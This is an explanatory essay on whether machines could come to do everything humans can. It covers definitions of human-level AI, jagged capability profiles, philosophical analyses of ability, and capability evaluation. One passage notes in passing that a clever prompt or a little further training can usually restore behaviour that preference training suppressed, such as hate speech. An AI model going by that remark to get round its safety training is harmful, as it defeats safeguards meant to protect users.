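# Could machine capabilities come to include every human capability?

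## What does it mean to say machines could do everything humans can?

The inclusion claim is that machines do, or could do, everything humans can do. It is about capabilities, meaning things an agent would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if it tried. Examples include doing arithmetic, tying shoelaces and comforting a friend. People have argued over versions of the claim since the first electronic computers, and more recently researchers have tried to forecast when it might come true.

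In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people of the time thought no machine would ever do: be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. The list mixes capabilities, such as learning from experience, with feelings, such as enjoying strawberries. Turing suspected that many of these claims were really objections about consciousness.

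People seldom offered any support for the items, and Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Someone living in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, each good for one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concluded that machines had to be this way. Turing compared such people to English children who conclude that the whole world speaks English and see no point in learning French. The list could still be right even if people believed it for this reason, and Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own side.

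Half a century later, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig revisited the list in their textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, under the name "the argument from disability". By then programs played chess, steered cars and diagnosed diseases. One had marked millions of essays for a business-school entrance exam and agreed with human markers 97% of the time, about as often as two human markers agree with each other. Russell and Norvig still counted open-ended conversation among the things computers did badly, but chatbots now do it routinely. This history is a reason to doubt any claim of a permanent limit based on what current machines can't do. But concluding that machines will master the rest of the list because they have mastered some of it would also be an induction of the kind Turing criticized, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

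The founders of AI as a field stated the optimistic view in general form. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a request for funding for a 1956 summer meeting, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured, without proof, that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also made a far more practical prediction, that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on some part of the problem in a single summer. That prediction could fail even if the conjecture were true, or succeed even if it were false.

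### The claim in set terms

If H is the set of all human capabilities and M is the set of all machine capabilities, the inclusion claim is that H ⊆ M, meaning that every human capability is also a machine capability. M can also include capabilities that humans lack, and it already does. Russell and Norvig give the example of adding up ten billion ten-digit numbers, which no person could finish in a lifetime.

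Two sets can also partly overlap, with each holding things the other lacks. For example, a pocket calculator and its owner can both do arithmetic, but the calculator can do sums that the owner can't, and only the owner can tie shoelaces. The human capabilities that machines lack at a given time are the remainder, written H \ M, and inclusion holds when the remainder is empty. If an engineer builds a robot that ties laces, the remainder shrinks by one.

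Comforting a friend is harder to classify, because much depends on how one describes the task. A machine might manage it if the friend only has to feel better after talking, but no machine can, however well it talks, if the task requires another human being to care enough to come round.

Since the claim covers every member of H, one permanent exception would refute it, and no number of successes short of the whole set would prove it. A gap in today's machines is not a permanent exception, though, because M grows as people build new machines. The M of 1950 or of 2026 is a small part of what all possible machines could do. Turing said explicitly that he was asking about "imaginable computers" and not the ones then available. The people who claimed the disabilities he listed had in effect assumed that machines would never do what the machines of their day could not.

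### Different claims under one name

People often have different claims in mind when they disagree about whether machines could do everything humans can. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, defines "human-level AI" as AI that can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately, and then mostly discusses what "approximately" might cover.

The meaning of "everything humans can do" depends on which capabilities count. Turing considered only intellectual ones. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell which is which. Hiding them keeps physical differences out of the comparison, since Turing saw no reason to penalize a machine for losing beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He closed by hoping that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields",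 which exclude physical skills such as tying shoelaces. Machines could have every human cognitive capability and still lack many physical ones, so the claim about cognitive capabilities is much weaker than the claim about all tasks. AI Impacts notes that people also use "human-level" for narrower lists, such as economically valuable skills or just the skills used in AI research.

In its weakest sense, "could" means that nothing in logic, mathematics or physics rules the machine out. Russell and Norvig point out that a computer with k bits of storage can hold exactly 2ᵏ programs, so in principle one can find the best program for it by testing them all. A thousand bits allow about 10³⁰¹ programs, too many for anyone ever to test, and even the best might not match a person. A stronger sense is feasibility, which means that people could build the machine with resources and knowledge they could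 obtain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a stricter test for individual tasks. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. A forecast adds a date, so someone can believe a robot nurse is possible in principle and still expect to see none this century.

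Versions of the claim also differ on whether cost counts. AI Impacts finds that common usage is mixed on whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level". Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, observes that people tend to imagine the expensive machine and an affordable one arriving together, though they might arrive years apart. The affordable machine matters for wages and economic growth, but safety could become a concern sooner, because even a machine that is very expensive to run might do serious damage.

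The meaning of the claim depends partly on how closely machines must match human performance. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser, and their haircuts are slightly worse but very cheap. On a strict reading, AI would not be human-level at hairdressing even though no human hairdressers were left. On a loose reading, a machine counts as human-level if buyers prefer what it makes, but plenty of ordinary machinery already meets that standard, and nobody would call it human-level. AI Impacts also considers waiters. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, machines have failed to replace humans in that job, but this makes little other difference to the world. AI Impacts concludes that replacing humans in every economically useful skill is too high a bar for what interests most people. That is a fair reason not to treat strict inclusion as the only milestone worth watching, though it leaves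 open whether machines could reach it.

The best-known single definition is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues used in their survey. HLMI is achieved when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member", and to consider feasibility, not adoption. HLMI requires more than the plain inclusion claim because machines must be better and cheaper than humans, not just as good. But it is also weaker in one way, since the jury clause excludes by definition some of the human capabilities that might be hardest for machines to match.

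Even this careful wording left room for different readings. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, which they defined in almost the same words, with "occupation" in place of "task", yet the researchers' forecasts for it were more than sixty years later. The survey team could not explain the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and not when they read "task". The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has also changed. An earlier questionnaire for AI researchers, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces, used the term for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The words "most" and "typical" make that a much easier target, so a forecast made under one definition does not apply to the other.

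### Uneven profiles

So far we have treated a capability as something an agent either has or lacks, but most capabilities come in degrees. An agent's capability profile lists its level on each of several abilities. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability in the list. The first agent's capabilities include the second's only if it dominates the second, so a good average is not enough.

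An AI system can outperform humans on average without matching them at every task, because AI systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Researchers often call this jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it by taking a model's score on a task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The average of these two results is above the human average, even though the model did worse than most people at the puzzles.

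Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both benchmarks, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations. Two benchmarks are far too few to judge a model by, and Morris and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method. Still, the scores show that a model's profile can remain uneven even when its lowest point is above the human average. Morris and colleagues also call jaggedness an "anthropocentric concept". People are also better at some things than others, and a machine seems jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours.

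In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, who coined the phrase "jagged frontier" with co-authors in 2023, describes two ways AI's uneven abilities could develop. In Tomas Pueyo's picture, human ability stays roughly the same while AI ability grows, until AI surpasses every human even at the things it is relatively bad at. In Colin Fraser's picture, which Mollick leans towards, AI becomes superhuman in many areas but never quite covers everything humans can do, perhaps because some weakness persists, such as the inability to form lasting memories of new tasks. The unevenness alone doesn't show which picture is right. Mollick also observes that AI companies work on whatever is holding their systems back, so a weakness that looks permanent can disappear quite suddenly. This weakens any case for Fraser's picture that rests on the gaps of a particular year.

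AI Impacts points out that if machine skills improve at different rates, they will pass the human level at different times, and a machine will match humans at everything only when its last skill reaches that level. Suppose that ten skills pass the human level one year apart and that each keeps doubling every year. When the tenth reaches the human level, the first will be at 2⁹, or 512, times that level. So the first "human-level" machine would look, in AI Impacts' phrase, "very super-human". Grace gives the example of arithmetic, in which any such machine would be far beyond us from the start.

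The argument assumes that skills keep improving after they pass the human level. Some skills, such as tying a shoelace, have little room to improve, and on such tasks the machine's lead would have to come from speed or price. The lead would also be smaller if a single advance closed many gaps at once. But machines are already far past the human level at arithmetic and much else, so a machine that could do everything people can would certainly be much better than them at some things. The common picture of a machine that competes with people on even terms is probably wrong.

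### From infrahuman to superhuman

The term "human-level" suggests a humanlike balance of abilities, which no machine is likely to have, so it helps to compare machines with people one domain at a time. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives a scale for these comparisons, with computer chess as its running example.

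| Rung | The AI compared with humans in the domain | Computer chess |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its human operators cannot | 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but capable of surprising moves | 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Just before 1996 |
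| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |

At the lowest level, a machine's operators can do everything it can, so its capabilities (M) are a subset of theirs (H). This relation, M ⊆ H, is the reverse of the inclusion claim. Chess programs passed this level long before they could beat a master, and for some time after that the two sets overlapped, each containing capabilities the other lacked.

A machine that always beats humans may still lack some human ability. Arbital allows for a program that astonishes human masters with its play but occasionally makes a move that they, unlike the program, can see is wrong. It therefore sets a further threshold, "efficient", which a machine reaches when human advice can no longer improve its performance at all. Arbital dates this threshold in chess to around 2016, a decade after machines began to win every time.

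As of late 2026, machines still can't do everything humans can, even in the work that AI companies know best. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, double the March figure. The estimates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

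## What does it take to have a capability?

Saying that an agent "can" do a task doesn't specify how often it must succeed or how much help it may have. If OpenAI's agents complete just under half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, nobody can say whether such research belongs in the machine set M until someone specifies both. The human set H is no better defined.

A person who has never studied Finnish can speak it in one sense, since they have the right kind of throat and brain, but not in another. An ape can't speak it in either sense. The philosopher David Lewis concluded that what someone can do depends on which facts we have in mind. In *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, Garrett (2026) states the theory as the claim that, relative to certain facts, someone can do a thing if and only if doing it is compatible with those facts. Garrett objects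 that the theory gets the Finnish example wrong if "compatible" means logically compatible. Speaking Finnish without having learned it would be astonishing but not contradictory, so on that reading a lack of lessons wouldn't prevent anyone from being able to speak it.

Lewis may need a stronger notion of compatibility, but the meaning of "can" clearly shifts with context. Someone who credits people with every language they could learn, but machines only with the languages they already have, is using "can" in two different senses.

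### Succeeding if one tries

The best-known definition of ability is the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds in outline in David Hume. On this analysis, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to. This gets most ordinary cases right. A person sitting still can walk because they would walk if they tried, and most adults can't jump over a house because they would fail if they tried.

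The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, so the conditional is true. But he can't bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one. The analysis can also fail in the other direction. A good golfer may try to make an easy putt and miss, yet she presumably had the ability to make it.

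Defenders of the analysis answer the golf case by separating general from specific ability, though this doesn't help with the sweets case. A concert pianist on a train without a piano has the general ability to play a sonata but lacks the specific ability to play it then. If the conditional analysis is only about specific ability, the golfer lacked that ability when she missed but kept her general ability throughout.

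The inclusion claim is about general abilities, since a robot that can tie laces still has that ability when it has no shoe to tie. But a general ability can still be limited to narrow conditions. The encyclopedia describes a tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court, with little wind and no distractions. Similarly, a robot that could fold towels only in the laboratory where it learned would not match a person who can fold them anywhere.

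Having an ability, in the sense that matters here, takes more than doing something once. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once but can't repeat it. Kenny also pointed out that a person who can draw a card that is either red or black on request may not be able to draw a red one when asked for red, or a black one when asked for black. So a machine that matches humans on a broadly described task may not match them on the narrower tasks it includes.

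The philosopher Romy Jaster has more recently proposed that someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. By this standard, the golfer has the ability, because she would sink most such putts, and the darts player doesn't. The proposal doesn't specify the proportion or the relevant situations, so anyone comparing humans with machines has to choose both.

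### What trying means for a machine

It isn't obvious that a language model tries to do anything. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis so that it applies whether or not models have intentions. Their running example is an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

An evaluator has to decide what would count as Kevin doing this. They could hand him vases to label, or ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. His performance on vases from another dynasty would be good evidence only if those vases resembled Ming ones closely enough. The evaluator must then fix the background conditions, such as the lighting, the time allowed and whether Kevin may touch the glaze. For a language model, these include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking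 each word of the answer using the scores the model assigns to possible words. Harding and Sharadin count only the function that produces these scores as the model, though they admit this boundary is largely a convention.

On their account, a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. They suggest a behavioural test, in which the output should change when a detail that matters to the task is altered, but not when other details are. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything would also give the correct sum, but it would fail the test because its answer would stay the same when the numbers changed.

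A model then has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test cases whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and prepare many test cases.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the model on every case under each set.
4. Discard the outputs on which the model was not trying, using a test chosen in advance.
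5. Check whether there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the cases that remain.

The fourth step guards against success by coincidence. BERT, an early language model, scored well on deciding whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Researchers found that it did so largely through three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Neither model's high score showed that it had the ability the test was meant to measure. But if an evaluator discards most of the outputs at this step, the few that remain are weak evidence.

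Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test also has limits. It can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a text and merely tracking which words tend to occur together. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input matters, so an evaluator has no irrelevant details to vary.

Lehrer's example of the sweets has a counterpart in AI models too. Developers often train models on human preferences to stop them from producing hate speech, for example. A clever prompt or a little more training can usually bring the behaviour back, so Harding and Sharadin conclude that the capability survives and that the model has become less likely to try. If the training worked so well that no prompt ever made the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost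 the ability. One repair is to require that some action available to the model would lead to success. The case matters to the inclusion claim mostly because an evaluator who never sees an attempt has no successes or failures to count.

Harding and Sharadin's definition makes it much easier to show that a machine has a capability than that it lacks one. To show that a machine has a capability, an evaluator needs to find only one set of conditions under which it tries and reliably succeeds. Showing that it lacks the capability would require ruling out every set of conditions, including prompts that nobody has thought of. Claims about what is in the remainder, H \ M, are therefore less secure than claims about what is in M.

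### Performance and competence

A failure may come from the test rather than the agent. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains this with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

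Psychologists have long had to allow for constraints that can hide a capability. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Allowing for such constraints can also confirm a difference in capability. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

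Firestone recommends the same care with machines, and gives three ways to apply it:

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a vision system call a cat a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of such systems, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people machine limits.** One system labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". It could only choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with machines more often than chance would predict.
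- **Fit the task to each.** People's recognition of objects collapses when an image patch shrinks below a critical size, while machines' recognition seemed to fade gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches using people. With patches selected using machines, the machines showed the same collapse.

Some gaps between people and machines would remain even after all of Firestone's adjustments. For example, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone's conclusion covers only networks of that design, so it isn't evidence about machines in general.

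Firestone mostly wants to know whether machines process information as people do. Handicapping a machine can help answer that, but it is less useful for finding out what the machine can do. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions under which each model does best at the task, even if those conditions differ between models. Using the same prompt for every model may be unfair, because it could suit one model and hamper another. Somebody could put the answer in the prompt, but the model would then only be copying it, not trying to do the task, so the evaluator would discard the output.

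For the inclusion claim, people should get the same treatment and take the test rested and motivated, with clear instructions. The machine should also be compared with how people actually perform. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. A machine that makes an occasional silly mistake may still be as reliable as the people it is supposed to match.

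### How reliable is reliable enough?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability when the model's chance of success reaches a chosen threshold. This separates reliable solving from lucky guesses, but whether an agent has a capability then depends partly on the threshold chosen. An agent that solves a type of task 95% of the time has the capability at a threshold of 90% but not at 99%.

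The right threshold depends on what the capability is for. Suppose a job needs 20 steps in a row and one error ruins it. If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes the job only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps to finish nine jobs in ten.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the steps in a job are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, the agent finishes 95% of jobs. If errors are independent but the agent notices each failure and can retry that step once, it gets through each step 99.75% of the time and again finishes about 95% of jobs. People rely on checking too, and the errors of a person who never checked their work would accumulate in the same way.

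A much lower success rate may be enough when anyone can recognise a correct answer. If an agent finds a valid proof on 5% of independent attempts, then over 100 attempts it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. For dangerous capabilities, a single success may be all that matters.

An average also doesn't show how failures are spread across problems. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. But an average of 95% could come from an agent with a 95% chance of solving each problem, or from one that always solves 95% of the problems and never solves the rest. Trying again helps only the first agent. The second has a perfectly reliable capability for a narrower type of task.

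A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that the failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the model's answer, so it looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar cases.

### How much help is allowed?

Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model a few solved examples mainly gets it to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. Both kinds of prompt would count as background conditions, much like giving Kevin clear instructions and enough time.

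Doing part of the work for the agent is different. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task with no help, with correct answers to the smaller tasks it depends on, and with false answers to them. Suppose a model can't work out the average of the values in a chart but succeeds when given the values. It can calculate averages but has trouble reading charts, so it can't do the whole task. The unaided result is the relevant one if the human capability in question is doing the whole task alone, but the aided result helps to show what the model is missing.

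Further training makes it harder to draw the line between having a capability and lacking it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs explicit training to acquire. Harding and Sharadin consider a model that has had further training to be strictly a new model. But if very little training is enough to produce an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the old model already had it. How little is a matter of degree, and they suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to bring out.

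### Abilities an agent could learn

Most people can't speak Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, but many could learn it. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu uses this example in The Hinternet, an online magazine, while reconsidering an earlier argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible. That argument took the term to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Smith-Ruiu now thinks defenders of artificial general intelligence mean a system that could in principle learn to perform any such task. Such a system wouldn't need to know Karakalpak already, as long as it could work out the sounds and grammar when it first encountered the language and learn to converse in it, as a human linguist might.

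Smith-Ruiu complains that people slide between "can" and "could", and what a machine can already do is different from what it could learn to do. A model trained on plenty of Karakalpak might speak it well and still be unable to learn a language it had never seen. Another might know only English but learn quickly from a grammar book and a patient speaker. If a machine couldn't form lasting memories of new tasks, that would limit what it could learn much more than what it can already do.

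"Could learn" needs limits, because asking what a machine could learn with unlimited time and training is close to asking what any possible machine could do. One way to set limits is to make the learning part of the task. "Hold a conversation in Karakalpak after 500 hours with a teacher" is a capability like any other, and an evaluator can give a person and a machine the same hours and the same teacher. Learning also requires access. Smith-Ruiu mentions private versions of a language that exist only within a single bedroom. A machine that never hears one can't learn it, and neither can the neighbours, but both may have the ability to learn it and lack only the opportunity.

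## Whose capabilities make up the human set, and which machines make up the other?

Some people speak Karakalpak and most don't, so whether speaking it belongs in the human set H depends on whose abilities count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), treats this as a fatal problem for the phrase "human-level". People differ in culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, so "the level of a human" is not a definite standard. The phrase is indefinite on its own, but anyone comparing machines with people can say which people they mean. The inclusion claim then becomes several claims, one for each choice of people, and some are much harder to satisfy than others.

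### Which people?

The human set would be easiest for machines to match if it included only what a typical adult can do. Such a person can hold a conversation, cook a meal and look after a child for an afternoon, but can't remove an appendix or play the violin in an orchestra. A machine that matched the typical adult at everything could still lack most of the skills that take years of training. The typical adult is also partly an abstraction, since almost everyone is unusually good or bad at something.

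A much larger H contains everything that at least one person can do. It is the union of all the Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the set of things person i can do. For tasks that people do alone, finding the best person at each task gives the same H as pooling everybody's abilities. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, uses roughly this standard for "full" AGI, which it defines as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No human has that kind of intelligence, as the essay acknowledges, though a large group of top experts would have it between them.

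Teams can also do things that no member can do alone, such as perform a string quartet or build a suspension bridge, so counting what people can do together makes H larger again. Machines that could do everything teams can do could also do everything individuals can do, since a team can have one member, but machines that could match every individual might not be able to match every team.

### What a single brain proves

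People often argue that human-level machines must be possible because human brains exist. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) accepts a version of this argument but points out that no single brain is enough to support it. If "human-level" means doing every task as well as any person can, no brain has ever been human-level, because no one person can match everyone else at every task.

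Suppose a brain could hold only the information needed for one career. A machine able to take up any career would then need to store far more than a brain does, and it might cost more too. If there were a thousand careers with nothing in common, it would need about a thousand brains' worth of storage. So the existence of brains doesn't show that a machine with everyone's abilities could be built for the cost of one brain.

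All human brains together are a better precedent, because they form a physical system that can do any human task as well as the best person at it. AI Impacts counts the cost of a task as the labour of the person who does it, not the cost of maintaining the whole human race, which seems fair as long as everyone else has other work to do. But this system is a large population of different minds, so it supports the claim that many machines could together match us more directly than the claim that one machine could.

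### When a team beats a machine that beats its members

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind model mathematically how people with uneven abilities combine. They want to know when AI would transform the economy, so they study firms instead of isolated workers. Each agent, human or machine, has a capability vector, a capability profile written as a list of numbers (y₁, …, yₙ, y\*). The first n numbers measure productive skills, and the last measures coordination, or how well the agent works with others.

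Their main example has two productive skills, coding and writing. A coder scores (9, 1) and a writer scores (1, 9). To get a single score for a firm's competence, Imas and colleagues average its members' coding scores and their writing scores, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here a is average coding and b is average writing. A coder working alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both, which gives 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining different strengths "mosaic intelligence".

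The gain comes from using a harmonic mean, which a low score drags down. With an ordinary average, each specialist alone would score 5 and so would the team, so teaming up would bring no benefit. The harmonic mean suits jobs in which the weaker part holds back the whole, such as software with excellent code and a manual nobody can follow. It would be a poor choice if customers bought the code and the manual separately.

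Now add two imaginary machines to the example, one scoring (4, 4) and the other (6, 6).

| Agent or team | Coding | Writing | Competence (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Writer alone | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| First machine | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Balanced human team | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second machine | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first machine has a higher competence score than any individual but loses to the team. An evaluator who tested people one at a time would conclude that the machine had surpassed them, but a customer would still get better software from the team. The second machine beats the team too, yet it is worse at coding than the team's coders and worse at writing than its writers. "Code at level 9" is in H and not in M, so the remainder isn't empty. A machine can therefore be better overall than a whole team without having every capability the team has.

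The second machine's win over the team also depends on how the team divides its work. Averaging everyone's scores assumes each member spends equal time on coding and writing, which makes little sense for a coder who can barely write. Imas and colleagues also give a version in which firms assign each member to the tasks that suit them. One coder who only codes and one writer who only writes then supply 9 of each skill, while two copies of the second machine supply 6 of each, so the people win. A machine scoring 7 at coding and 20 at writing would still beat the human pair, with a harmonic mean of about 10.4 against their 9, even though it codes worse than the human coder.

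### The capability envelope

Imas and colleagues define the capability envelope as the set of all average profiles that some mix of people could reach. Mathematically, it is the convex hull of the people's capability vectors, meaning all their weighted averages. With only coders and writers, it is the straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9). A team that is three-quarters coders has an average profile of (7, 3).

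The paper defines several regimes for AI by comparing a machine with the people in the economy:

- A machine is *minimal AGI* if it lies within the human envelope, so that some mix of people has the same average profile.
- It is *supercompetent* if it beats every human at every productive skill.
- It is *supercooperative* if output per copy keeps growing without limit as an all-AI firm adds copies.
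- It is *superintelligent* if it dominates the whole envelope, which requires it to be at least as good as the best human at every skill and at coordination.

Superintelligence in this sense implies inclusion for all the abilities on the list. Supercompetence implies it only for the productive skills, and minimal AGI doesn't imply it for any of them. The example has a third type of worker, the coordinator, who scores 1 at both coding and writing. If we ignore the coordination scores, the envelope of all three types is a triangle with corners at (9, 1), (1, 9) and (1, 1). The (4, 4) machine lies inside this triangle and counts as minimal AGI, but a machine that scored only (1, 1) would also count.

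The (6, 6) machine lies outside the triangle because no mix of people has coding and writing scores that add up to more than 10. But it doesn't dominate the triangle, which would take a score of at least 9 in both skills. So it is neither minimal AGI nor superintelligent by the formal definitions. In an introductory example, the paper uses "minimal AGI" differently, for machines that at least match the average person working alone but don't beat the best person at every skill. The (6, 6) machine would qualify under that definition, so two people could disagree about whether to call it AGI even if they agreed about everything it can do.

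These comparisons all leave out coordination, which can greatly affect what a team achieves. In the model, adding two coordinators to a workforce of twelve specialists raises total output from about 165 to 182 units, even though the coordinators would come last in any test of coding or writing. A team of real people could also do much worse than its average skills suggest if its members misunderstand each other or pursue different goals. The human set for teams therefore depends on how well people work together as well as on what each can do.

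### Are humans a good yardstick?

Some researchers doubt that machines should be measured against people. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said humans are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

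Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

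Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the sceptical case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people call themselves general only because they define generality by what humans do. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking and handling objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for machines, while chess is hard for us and easy for them, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals can also do things that people can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

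Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they consider far from obvious, these limits mean that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people think of themselves as general because they can't see their own blind spots.

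Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. If H included everything a person could compute with unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop with the same resources could compute all of it too, and the comparison wouldn't show which tasks either can do in practice. But Hassabis's point about inventing chess still holds. Humans can also invent a game worth playing for centuries, and a chess program's ability to beat Carlsen doesn't show that it can do the same.

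*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, assumes that humans have general intelligence and calls the opposite view coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse" to pursue. It also accepts that human intelligence comes in degrees. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, it sets out three tiers of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second requires expert achievements such as olympiad gold medals, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries that few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading language models already meet the first two. That would mean the models match many people, but they could still lack many of the capabilities in H if H contains everything that anyone can do.

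Assuming that humans are general doesn't answer Goldfeder and colleagues, but the inclusion claim doesn't need that assumption. However small a part of all possible tasks H is, one can still ask whether machines could do everything in it. If human abilities are as narrow as LeCun believes, including them all is a more modest achievement than the word "general" suggests, which if anything makes inclusion easier to believe. The sceptics' argument counts against using H to measure intelligence in the abstract, but not against using it to find out which of the things people do machines could also do.

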